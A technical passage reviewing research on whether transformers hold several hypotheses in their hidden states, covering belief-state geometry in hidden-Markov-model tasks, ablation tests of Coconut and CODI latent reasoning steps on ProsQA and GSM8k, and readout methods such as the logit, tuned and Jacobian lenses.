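In the other well-studied case, which has no graph or latent steps, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict tokens from a hidden Markov model (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*). A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token each time. The network receives only the tokens, so to predict well it needs to estimate which hidden state the process is in. Bayes' rule gives the best possible estimate exactly.

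One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state tends to persist and mostly produces its own token. For each token $x$, a matrix $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one state (row) to another (column). The matrix for B, $T^{(B)}$, contains these probabilities:

| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
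| From state 1 | 0.0675 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.00375 | 0.765 | 0.00375 |
| From state 3 | 0.00375 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 |

If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of three probabilities, the belief after token $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator simply makes the probabilities add up to 1.

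Before any token, each state has a probability of one third. If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next is B, multiplying this row by $T^{(B)}$ gives (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085). Dividing by their sum, 0.163, gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The second state is now the most likely, but the first is still quite likely. An ideal predictor has to keep both possibilities, with these weights, for this sequence.

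Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's final hidden state, a vector of 64 numbers, to the correct belief. The beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal inside a triangle, and the fitted points reproduced it with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A flexible enough fit could reproduce any shape, so they ran several controls. They fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, and the error was similar. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually over training, and the error fell as the network's predictions improved.

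In Mess3, however, each belief gives different probabilities for the next token. The network has to produce those probabilities anyway, so finding the belief in its last layer is not very surprising. A second process, RRXOR, repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about this process, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the network's representations of these beliefs were. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.95$), and distances between next-token probabilities for only 31%. The network therefore represented differences between beliefs even when they matter only for predicting later bits.

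Shai and colleagues found these beliefs only when they joined the vectors from all layers. The final layer did not contain them, and no single layer represented them well. A test that examines one layer at a time would therefore have missed that the network was tracking several hypotheses. Linear readouts can fail in a similar way; for example, Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

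### How the belief gets there

Bayes' rule updates the previous belief with each new token, but attention processes all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, investigated how one-layer transformers cope with this on Mess3. They found that attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each token:

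$$\Pr(S) + \sum_s \big[\Pr(S \mid z_s) - \Pr(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the current hidden state and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Each correction does not depend on the other tokens. For the sequence A, B above, the corrections add up to (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), which can't be probabilities because one is negative. The true belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The feed-forward network after attention then reshapes the result to nearly match the true belief. The formula matched the network most closely for processes whose tokens reveal less about the hidden state than they do in this example.

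The choice of layer to test matters even when the network clearly holds several hypotheses at once. Just after attention, the activations form an orderly pattern that depends on every hidden state but isn't the Bayesian belief. A probe trained on the correct beliefs would fit this pattern imperfectly, and a researcher could mistake the imperfect fit for partial collapse.

Another complication is that a network can represent the independent parts of a process separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five small processes into one stream of tokens. A belief about every combination of their hidden states would need 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about the five processes need 10. The trained networks used about 10, with the belief about each process in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. When the processes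 were not independent, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later in training.

Storing a separate belief about each step can lose information about which alternatives belong together. Suppose a model represents two complete plans, "wug, then blicket" and "zug, then plim". If it stores an even split between wug and zug for the first step and a separate even split between blicket and plim for the second, a readout will find all four names, but the state no longer excludes "wug, then plim". So finding several alternatives at each of two steps doesn't show that the model holds several complete plans.

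All of these experiments use artificial tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. While a language model wrote the text, Jerpelea pushed its hidden states along one of eight unrelated directions, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction on a ring. A smaller network then trained on the text. A linear map from the smaller network's best layer to the correct belief about the current direction had an $R^2$ of 0.49. The network identified the direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer that knew exactly how the text had been produced.

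Jerpelea also trained a control network on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring. It scored 0.41 on the same documents as the original network. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the direction in recent words, and only the difference of 0.08 suggested that the original network had learned how the directions follow one another. Researchers need a control like this to interpret the fit even when they know the correct belief.

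### Is a belief the same as reasoning over hypotheses?

There is a good case that a belief holds several hypotheses at once. It gives weights to rival possibilities, at most one of which is true, and each new token strengthens some and weakens others. The arithmetic also resembles graph search. Multiplying the belief $\eta$ by $T^{(x)}$ moves every possible hidden state one step forward, in proportion to its weight, and adds up the results. The constructed transformer does much the same with nodes when it follows all matching links at once.

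The resemblance is mathematical, however, and the networks may compute the result differently. Shai and colleagues state in the 2024 paper that they did not test whether their networks use the beliefs for Bayesian updating. In the one-layer networks of Piotrowski and colleagues, attention rebuilds the belief at each position from the tokens, so each belief is an end result and can't be an input to the belief at the next position. Coconut, by contrast, feeds each latent step back into the network, so a mixture in one step can shape the next.

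The source of the uncertainty also differs. A belief about a hidden Markov model changes as new evidence arrives, whereas the prompt at the Rex fork already contains everything needed to answer, and the model has to work out where each branch leads. A network could be very good at weighing evidence and still be unable to follow two branches. The belief-tracking networks can therefore be used to check whether a readout recovers several weighted alternatives from one input, but not to calibrate a test of whether a model develops several branches in parallel. The constructed transformer is the better reference for that test.

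Together, the constructed and trained networks show that a transformer can hold several alternatives at once and that researchers can detect them in small models. Ablation is needed to test whether a trained model's answers depend on its latent steps. The trained graph-search networks also had two advantages over larger language models. Each node had its own token, and the networks had never learned to expect a single word at every position. A readout that works on these networks may fail on a pretrained model whose candidates are spread over several tokens and whose embeddings overlap.

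## Checking that the latent steps are needed

Suppose a Coconut model solves the Rex puzzle, and a readout finds wug and zug in its second latent step. If the model gives the same answer without that step, the presence of wug and zug there doesn't explain how the model solves the puzzle. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore recommend verifying that a model needs its latent steps on a given dataset before studying what the steps contain. They ran their own readout experiments only on arithmetic because their models didn't need latent steps on the logic tasks.

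The check requires only a way to alter the latent steps and count the right answers. It doesn't need a probe or labels for intermediate steps.

### Ways to disable a latent step

The simplest method is to remove the latent steps. The researcher places the marker that closes latent mode straight after the one that opens it, so the model has to answer from the question alone. In early stopping, the researcher instead inserts the closing marker after one, two or more of the usual six steps to see how accuracy grows with the number of steps.

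Both methods shorten the input, and the model may handle the unfamiliar length badly. To keep the length unchanged, the researcher can instead replace a step with zeros, add heavy noise to it, swap in a step from another problem, or use the average of that step over many problems. The average contains nothing specific to the current problem but is closer to a normal latent step than zeros or heavy noise. A step from another problem is a real latent step with the wrong content.

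Models with latent steps usually also learn from written solutions, so their high scores could come from the solutions instead of the steps. To separate these effects, researchers retrain one model on the same data to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent steps.

The scoring method also affects the result. If the researcher only compares the probabilities of "blicket" and "gorple", a model that has lost all relevant information should score about 50%. If the model can write anything, it may name neither and score far lower, so a score well below 50% suggests that the change has disrupted the model's output as well as its reasoning.

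### Fine-tuned models on ProsQA

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained Coconut versions of GPT-2 and of three models from SmolLM2, a family of small language models. They then removed all the latent steps and compared the probabilities of the two options:

| Base model | Written reasoning | Coconut | Coconut without latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
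| SmolLM2-135M | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The largest drop, one percentage point, is three of the 300 validation problems. Latent steps may still matter for a small minority of problems. In a separate set of 500, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found 17 that a Coconut model answered correctly only with latent steps.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe used early stopping to measure what share of its reasoning steps a model needs before it settles on its usual answer. On ProsQA, GPT-2 needed an average of 97.7% of the steps with written reasoning, 4.0% with CODI and none with Coconut. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 74.7%, 0.7% and 0.0%. Replacing the latent steps with their averages changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. These steps didn't make the models more confident either, since the average probability of the final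 answer was close to 1 however many steps the model took.

In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared Coconut and CODI with two methods that train the latent steps more directly. SIM-CoT adds an objective that requires each latent step to contain enough information to reconstruct the matching written step. CoLaR trains each latent step to match the average representation of several consecutive tokens of written reasoning. When Cui and colleagues varied the number of latent steps on ProsQA, accuracy hardly changed for any method except CoLaR, whose accuracy fell to about 50% with no latent steps.

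They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 100 to every number in the latent vector just before the answer. In GPT-2 this noise has a typical length of about 2,800, compared with 24 for an ordinary latent step, so it drowns out the original content. The accuracies on ProsQA were:

| Base model | Condition | Coconut | CODI | SIM-CoT | CoLaR | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
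| GPT-2 | Normal | 97.8% | 80.8% | 80.6% | 77.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-2 | Noise | 89.0% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 46.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Normal | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Noise | 99.4% | 99.6% | 97.6% | 60.9% | 0.4% |

In a later experiment, Cui and colleagues give a second figure for GPT-2 Coconut under noise, 97.8%. By either figure, the model kept most of its accuracy.

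For written reasoning, adding the noise to the last token before the answer cut accuracy to almost zero. Guessing would give 50%, so the noise must have stopped the model from naming either option in most cases. A drop in accuracy under noise is therefore weak evidence that the model needed the information in the vector, while high accuracy under noise is much better evidence that it didn't.

### Where the accuracy comes from

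Most of Coconut's advantage on ProsQA over a model that answers directly came from training on written solutions, which the direct model had never seen. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained the two separately from GPT-2, Coconut scored 98.0% and the direct model scored 76.0%. They then trained a single model in three modes. It scored 94.2% both with latent steps and when it answered directly, and 88.2% with written reasoning. The corresponding Llama model scored 99.8% both with latent steps and directly.

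Three-mode training teaches the model to answer directly, so it may create an ability that ordinary Coconut lacks. On ProsQA, though, the removal tests show that ordinary Coconut can also answer directly. Three-mode training can also weaken latent reasoning. On GSM8k, the three-mode GPT-2 model scored 22.1% with latent steps, compared with 33.1% for ordinary Coconut.

Aswal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a matched control called pause-as-thought. It goes through the same staged training as Coconut, but its latent steps are learned vectors that are the same for every problem. It scored 95.4% on ProsQA, and 95.6% when they removed the vectors. The staged training was enough for high accuracy, without feedback from one latent step to the next.

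### The ProsQA shortcut and how to block it

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models find the answer in a single pass over the question and then copy it through the latent steps. Their readouts support this because the target already dominates at the first step. Cui and colleagues give an example from Coconut in which the answer was "gerpus". Excluding one position that always attracts attention, the positions the model attended to most while writing this word were all in the question. In an arithmetic example, the most attended positions were mostly latent steps.

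It is less clear how a single pass produces the answer, but the model may be using a surface cue. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found one in PrOntoQA, an older dataset that ProsQA was designed to improve on. Always moving to the category with the most onward links solves every PrOntoQA problem, so a model can succeed largely by counting how often each name appears. In one problem, for example, Max is both a vumpus and a lorpus. Vumpus links to two further categories and lorpus to one, and the correct path goes through vumpus.

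They don't report a similar rule for ProsQA. GPT-2 may instead use its twelve layers to carry out a real search while it reads the question. It would then be reasoning without the latent steps, and removing those steps can't distinguish this from relying on a surface cue. In both cases, the computation that produces the answer happens outside the latent steps.

Surface cues are easier to block if problems come in pairs. Suppose the Rex puzzle also mentions feps, and nothing links Rex to them. In one version, every wug is a blicket and every fep is a gorple. In the other, every wug is a gorple and every fep is a blicket. Each name appears the same number of times in both versions, but the answer changes from blicket to gorple. A rule that only counts names will therefore be right on one version and wrong on the other.

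Pairs don't prevent a model from doing a real search in one pass. To rule that out, the paths must be long enough that a model trained to answer directly does no better than guessing. This direct-answer model should also be trained on the written solutions, as the three-mode models were. Otherwise its accuracy will understate what a single pass can achieve, as the gap between 76.0% and 94.2% shows.

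Cui and colleagues changed the training instead of the task. Ordinary Coconut training has the model predict the final answer at every stage, so the model can learn to go directly from question to answer. In their version, the early stages train the model to predict only the next step. Later stages also mix in examples from earlier ones, so the model keeps practising with fewer latent steps. With both changes, GPT-2 scored 93.6% on ProsQA normally and 4.4% under noise. With only one change, it still scored about 94% under noise. The 4.4% is again far below 50%, so part of the drop probably comes from disrupted output. Replacing the steps with averages would better test whether the model needs their content.

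In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) added shortcuts to the training data. They trained a Coconut version of Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice exam questions whose correct option was C about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of its wrong answers were C, compared with about 30% for a model trained on balanced data. In another experiment, the training questions came with passages that hinted at the answer. Accuracy was then close to 100% on test questions with a helpful passage, 13% with no passage and almost zero when the passage favoured a wrong answer.

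So Coconut readily learns a shortcut when the data contains one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that latent steps encourage this. Their evidence is that errors caused by the passages rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced latent steps. But the model had also seen the biased data twice by then. A written-reasoning model trained for equally long on the same data would show how much of the rise was due to the latent steps.

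### Arithmetic gives a different result

The same training methods produce models that do need their latent steps on arithmetic. Aswal and colleagues removed the steps from four models based on GPT-2:

| Model | ProsQA | ProsQA, steps removed | GSM8k | GSM8k, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
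| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

The 95% confidence intervals on GSM8k extend at most 2.7 points either side, so Coconut's fall from 35.7% to 7.7% is far too large to be due to chance. Pause-as-thought lost 5 points even though its vectors contain nothing about the problem, which suggests that some of the benefit of latent steps comes from giving the model extra positions in which to compute.

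The last model improved by about 8 points without its latent steps. It is a variant of Coconut that was sometimes trained on examples from other stages, including stages with more written reasoning. Cui and colleagues mixed stages in a similar way, and their model wrote out the remaining reasoning when given fewer latent steps. The variant may have done the same, since its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a model trained on written reasoning. After removing latent steps, researchers should therefore check whether the model has replaced them with text.

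Noise also greatly reduced accuracy on GSM8k. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 34.1% to 3.8% with Coconut and from 43.6% to 8.9% with CODI. The Llama models' accuracy fell less, from 37.0% to 20.6% with Coconut and from 55.6% to 27.5% with CODI. Even on arithmetic, these models solve many problems without usable latent steps.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested which latent steps matter by setting one at a time to zero and measuring the flip rate, the share of problems on which the answer changed. On GSM8k, the flip rate was around 10–20% or higher for several models and often peaked at a middle step. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it was mostly below 10%. Larger base models had lower flip rates, and Coconut generally had higher ones than CODI.

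A flip can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the flip rate does not measure lost accuracy. Zeros are unlike any normal latent step, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that using zeros may push the model into unusual states. They compared zeros with five alternatives based on averages and noise. In the CODI model used for this comparison, the same steps stood out with each method, although weaker changes caused fewer flips.

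### Models trained from scratch

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained networks from random initial weights on the simplified version of ProsQA used by Zhu and colleagues. These networks do depend on their latent steps. In the most widely reported run, a two-layer network fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without them. Three further runs at each depth give a more reliable picture (averages with standard deviations):

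| Layers | Single run, with / without | Three runs, with | Three runs, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.5% / 13.8% | 96.0 ± 0.9% | 30.9 ± 8.4% |
| 4 | 96.2% / 16.0% | 96.9 ± 1.2% | 33.2 ± 25.0% |
| 8 | 95.2% / 53.0% | 83.4 ± 2.5% | 67.9 ± 5.5% |
| 12 | 91.2% / 34.1% | 71.7 ± 8.8% | 54.4 ± 23.4% |

For two layers, the average drop is 65 points, smaller than in the single run. Without latent steps, the network scores below the 50% expected from guessing. This may be because it learned in training to predict the first node on the path after one latent step, the second after two, and so on. With no latent steps, it may name a node near the start instead of one of the two options.

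The main text of the paper states that greater depth doesn't lead to shortcuts, but the results from three runs suggest that it can. Eight-layer networks solved 67.9% of problems without latent steps, and one of the four-layer networks solved 61.8%. The appendix acknowledges that deeper networks can sometimes extract the answer directly. With twelve layers, results vary so much between runs that the average is a poor guide to how any one network performs.

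Width, the number of numbers in each hidden state, has a clearer effect in shallow networks. Each cell shows accuracy with and without latent steps:

| Width | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.8% / 40.6% | 35.3% / 35.1% |
| 64 | 64.9% / 62.3% | 63.2% / 62.5% |
| 128 | 67.1% / 60.6% | 61.3% / 60.4% |
| 256 | 75.4% / 27.2% | 66.6% / 60.6% |
| 384 | 91.6% / 57.8% | 90.5% / 32.7% |
| 768 | 96.7% / 32.0% | 96.2% / 16.0% |

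Narrow networks lose almost no accuracy when the latent steps are removed, because they never learned to use them. A small drop is therefore informative only if the model performs well with the steps in place. Extra layers don't make up for a lack of width. At width 64, accuracy was 64.9% with two layers and 68.3% with twelve. This fits the idea that a state needs enough dimensions to hold many nodes at once. But having more dimensions than tokens is not enough, since networks of width 64 and 128 did poorly with a vocabulary of only 40 tokens.

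Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also compared networks with about 15 million parameters each, making them narrower as they became deeper:

| Layers and width | With latent steps | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, width 768 | 96.0 ± 0.9% | 30.9 ± 8.4% |
| 4 layers, width 544 | 91.8 ± 4.9% | 39.7 ± 20.8% |
| 8 layers, width 384 | 81.6 ± 4.3% | 73.2 ± 1.4% |
| 12 layers, width 320 | 72.4 ± 7.1% | 70.0 ± 6.3% |

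They take this as evidence that width matters more than depth. But the twelve-layer networks of width 768 were no better, at 71.7%, and the eight-layer ones scored 83.4%, only slightly more than the 81.6% of the narrower ones. The decline in this table therefore seems to come mostly from depth, perhaps because deeper networks are harder to train with this method. The evidence for a width limit comes from the networks with two and four layers.

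For testing hypothesis superposition, the wide two-layer networks are the best candidates, because they solve the task and depend on their latent steps.

### Could the steps be active but redundant?

A network may have two routes to the same answer, one through the latent steps and one directly from the question. If researchers remove the steps, the model can still use the direct route, so accuracy stays the same even if the model normally uses both. Aswal and colleagues raise this objection to earlier removal studies and point out that language models often contain several circuits for the same behaviour. Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept that their models might search when the latent steps are present, even though the models don't need to.

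Results on arithmetic suggest that GPT-2 CODI does better with no latent steps than with uninformative ones. Aswal and colleagues removed the latent steps, and the model scored 25.6%. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe instead replaced each latent step with an average, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 10.7%. It was similarly low when Cui and colleagues used noise. The model probably has a direct route to the answer but relies on the latent steps whenever they are present. The three teams didn't all use the same trained copy of CODI, so the comparison needs repeating on a single model.

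Single-step tests can miss another kind of redundancy, in which later steps make up for a missing one. Li and colleagues set a step to zero and measured how the answer probabilities changed at each later step. In written reasoning, most of the effect appeared at the next step. In the latent models, the effect often skipped the next step and appeared later, so a low flip rate doesn't show that a step is empty.

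A good way to check whether a model bypasses its latent steps is to replace them with latent steps from a different problem. If the model uses them, the swap should sometimes change its answer. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. For Llama 3 8B with Coconut, the swap changed 17.9% of answers, though accuracy barely changed, from 60.9% to 61.0%. Swapping written reasoning instead changed 52.8% of answers and reduced accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. Across the four models, swapping changed 8–23% of answers with latent steps and 53–75% with written ones.

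So the latent steps did affect some answers, which comparing accuracy alone would have missed. But Zhang and colleagues trained these models to use latent steps on PrOntoQA, not on exam questions, so the effect may not be weak on tasks where a model has practised latent reasoning.

Redundancy is a less convincing explanation on ProsQA. Fine-tuned Coconut kept almost all of its accuracy when the latent steps contained only averages, and most of it under heavy noise. If the steps played an active role, misleading content should have caused more errors. Aswal and colleagues also used causal tracing, which restores selected hidden states in a run on a different problem, and found that restoring the latent steps did not help recover the original answer.

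### What each result allows researchers to conclude

The most useful pair of tests is removing the latent steps completely and, separately, replacing them with averages or with steps from other problems. The conclusions below assume that the model normally performs well and that the researcher has checked what it writes.

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Accuracy stays the same in both tests | The model doesn't need the steps for its accuracy on this task. They may still contain candidates, but these don't explain its success. |
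| Accuracy survives removal but falls with replacement | The model uses the steps when they are present, and has another route when they are not. |
| Accuracy falls with removal but survives replacement | The model needs the extra positions or the usual input format, but not information specific to the problem. |
| Accuracy falls in both tests | The model probably needs information in the steps, which makes them worth reading. The information could concern a single candidate. |
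| Accuracy falls well below guessing | The change has probably disrupted the output. The researcher should compare only the two options, or use a milder replacement. |
| A three-mode model does equally well without latent steps | Training can produce this accuracy without latent steps. Whether another model uses its own steps needs a separate test. |

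## Reading candidate answers out of a hidden state

If a model needs its latent steps, the next task is to find out which candidates they contain. A tester would normally start with the easiest readout, letting the model finish the problem in words, and then try the logit lens, lenses that correct for differences between layers, and trained probes. These readouts can give different results for the same hidden state because they measure different things.

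### Switching the model back to words

Coconut's staged training includes solutions that are partly latent and partly written, so if a researcher ends latent mode early, the model will write out the remaining steps. Hao and colleagues did this and recorded the probability of each name the model might write first.

A written step in ProsQA has the form "Every wug is a blicket", so the first name is the node the reasoning has reached. To compare wug and zug in the Rex puzzle, the researcher would stop after two latent steps, which replace "Rex is a dax" and "Every dax is a wug". A name's score is the product of the probabilities the model gives its tokens in turn. If "lempus" consists of the tokens "l", "emp" and "us", with probabilities of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95, its score is 0.33.

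In Hao and colleagues' published example, the starting entity, Alex, links to lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. Lempus had the highest score (0.33) after one latent step, and rorpus, a child of grimpus, had the highest (0.87) after two.

They interpreted this as breadth-first search, which explores every node at one distance from the start before moving further out. A greedy search would have gone from lempus to one of its own children. The model's written output fits their interpretation. It wrote a path to an irrelevant node with one latent step and solved the problem with two. A model trained on written reasoning reached a dead end and invented a link that wasn't in the question.

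However, lempus scored only 0.33, and four equally likely options would score 0.25 each. The model had therefore hardly committed to lempus before it moved to the branch through grimpus.

This readout works for names of any length and relies on a skill the model learned in training. Its main weakness is that the probabilities come from a later position, where the model can attend to both the question and the latent steps. It therefore measures what the model can do next with all the available information, which may be more than a single vector contains.

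Hao and colleagues reported the combined scores of the top candidates across the test set without saying which nodes these were. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also argue that the top candidate was the model's final answer, which the model would have given immediately if asked. This can't be true of the Alex example, because lempus is one link from Alex and rorpus is two, while ProsQA answers are at least three links from the start. But a model that has learned both to continue a half-written solution and to answer directly can produce a sensible next step on request even if it already has the answer, in which case the scores in the Alex example would look like a search that the model didn't need.

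### The logit lens on a latent step

The logit lens avoids the extra computation by applying the output matrix directly to the latent step. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so a token's score is the inner product of the latent step and the token's embedding. The score is high when the two point in similar directions, and a longer embedding raises it further.

The lens works well on arithmetic, where the models need their latent steps. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the lens to a GPT-2 Coconut model, the top tokens at three of its latent positions were 30, 40 and 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

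They then searched the top ten tokens at each position for complete solutions. When they also counted numbers from the question as available, they found a valid solution for 93% of the problems that this model answered correctly, and for 65–71% with three other models. Solutions to unrelated problems appeared only 2–8% of the time, so the top ten tokens rarely contain a solution by chance.

The lens is less reliable for finding rival answers. In another problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so she started with $60. The model answered 140, apparently because it added the 40 instead of subtracting it. At the answer position, 60 was the sixth most probable token, but this is weak evidence that the model held both answers, because 540, 1440 and 340 all ranked above 60 and none of them makes sense as an answer. They probably scored well because they look like 140.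 Across four models, the right answer was in the top ten for 47–56% of wrongly answered problems, but a list that long will often include nonsense answers too.

### Sorting the nodes into four groups

On ProsQA, a researcher can use the graph to check whether the high-scoring names are real alternatives. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied the output layer at each reasoning position, kept only the probabilities of names in the graph, and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then summed the probabilities within four groups: the correct next node, its wrong neighbours, the target and all other nodes. At the Rex fork, the first three groups are wug, zug and blicket.

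With written reasoning, fine-tuned GPT-2 gave most of the probability to the correct next node at early steps and to the target only at the last step. With Coconut, the target had most of the probability from the start, and the distribution hardly changed. In two-layer models trained from scratch, the correct next node had the most probability at intermediate steps, but its wrong neighbours had a substantial share. The same was true when the model had first learned to reason in words, though the distribution was slightly more concentrated.

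The result for fine-tuned GPT-2 seems to conflict with the Alex example, where the scores moved outwards through the graph, but both findings could hold for the same model. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe the original evidence as coming from the logit lens, but Hao and colleagues obtained their scores by switching the model back to words. The latent step could point mainly towards the target, while the model could still write an intermediate step when the format requires one. Running both readouts on one trained copy would settle whether both findings hold.

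The pattern in models trained from scratch also depends on depth. On three-step problems, probability moved along the path in models with two and four layers. In models with eight and twelve layers, the target appeared early and probability did not move along the path, much as in fine-tuned GPT-2. This fits the earlier finding that deeper models can often answer without their latent steps, and it limits the evidence for superposition to shallow models.

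Group totals need a baseline because the groups differ in size. A typical ProsQA graph has 23 nodes. If three of them are wrong neighbours, a readout that gives every node the same probability would give about 4% to the correct next node, 13% to the wrong neighbours, 4% to the target and 78% to the "other" group. On PrOntoQA, the "other" group had about 80% of the probability throughout Coconut's latent steps, so the readout may have found nothing. PrOntoQA answers are "True" or "False", which a readout restricted to node names can't detect.

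A baseline also helps interpret the 17 ProsQA problems that Coconut solved only with its latent steps. On these problems, the "other" group had about 70% of the probability and the target had 25–35%, which is several times what an even split would give the target.

Rescaling can also hide a weak signal. If all the names together have 1% of the model's probability and blicket has 0.6%, rescaling raises blicket to 60%. Researchers should report the names' original total probability.

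### Exploration or calibrated doubt?

Shallow models split probability between the two branches, which could mean that they explore both or only that they haven't identified the correct one. Their training makes the second explanation more likely than the graphs suggest, because they were trained to predict the next node on the path after each latent step. If a model can't yet distinguish wug from zug, this objective rewards it for splitting probability between them, whether or not it explores both.

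Hao and colleagues provide some evidence about where the doubt comes from by comparing each node's score with its height, the shortest distance from the node to a dead end. Nodes close to a dead end had clear-cut scores, high if they led to the answer and low if they didn't. Scores for nodes further away were more ambiguous. A model that can look only a few links ahead would produce this pattern. In the original Rex puzzle, zug is a dead end, so looking one link ahead is enough to reject it. Adding "every zug is a plim" should make zug harder to reject and raise its probability.

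Looking ahead is a limited kind of exploration, since the model has to examine what follows zug to reject it. But it may do this within a single pass and store only the resulting odds. The case for exploration is stronger in the two-layer models than in fine-tuned GPT-2 because the two-layer models need their latent steps. However, the four-group readout gives the same result whether the model goes on to develop both branches or just one.

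### Correcting for the layer

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents information in the same way as the last one. This assumption can fail even in a network whose hidden states contain just two numbers. Suppose the output matrix uses the first number as the score for zug and the second as the score for wug, and the layers after the middle one swap the two numbers. If the state at the middle layer is (1, 0), the logit lens gives zug the higher score, but the network outputs wug.

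The tuned lens deals with this by adding a linear map for each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final output. This training also biases the readout toward that output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found that when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the final output instead of that step. In a test for superposition, it could make a model seem to have settled on one answer in layers that still represented several.

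Gurnee and colleagues propose the Jacobian lens, which uses the effect of a hidden state on later computation instead of training a map to predict the output. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities. Each entry gives how much one number in the final state changes when one number in the earlier state changes slightly. The lens averages these matrices over positions and prompts:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s \le t}{\mathrm{average}}\;\; \frac{\partial h^{(L)}_t}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_s}$$

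Here $h^{(\ell)}_s$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $s$, and $h^{(L)}_t$ is the last layer's state at position $t$, which is either the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts. The readout is then

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h^{(\ell)})\big),$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation step. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, this is the ordinary logit lens. In the two-number example, $J_\ell$ is the matrix that swaps the numbers, so the lens correctly gives wug the higher score.

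Averaging over many prompts picks out what a state generally makes the model likely to say, now or later, and removes effects specific to one prompt. In experiments with Anthropic's Claude models, the Jacobian and logit lenses agreed closely in the last few layers. The Jacobian lens also gave meaningful results in earlier layers, where the logit lens is less reliable, but its results were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

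One prompt ended "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. In another experiment, the prompt named two strategies, repeating the last choice or switching, and only the one that suited the situation appeared strongly. A readout that only repeated words from the prompt would have shown both. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped such concepts inside the model and changed its answers, which is stronger evidence than a readout alone.

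Names that appear together in the lens aren't necessarily competing answers. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 all rose in the rankings through the middle layers and reached the top in that order. They are successive results in one calculation, just as dax and wug are successive nodes on one path. The lens also doesn't show how its words relate to one another, so we can't tell from it whether blicket is there as the next node or as the target.

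The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Numbers appeared only when the model was asked for the width or had to calculate with it.

For latent reasoning, the correction matters least for the latent step itself, because Coconut takes this vector from the last layer, where the two lenses give nearly the same result. The lenses are more likely to differ in the middle layers of the next pass, after the vector has been fed back in as an input. For those layers, the average should include runs with latent steps, because ordinary text contains no examples of this feedback.

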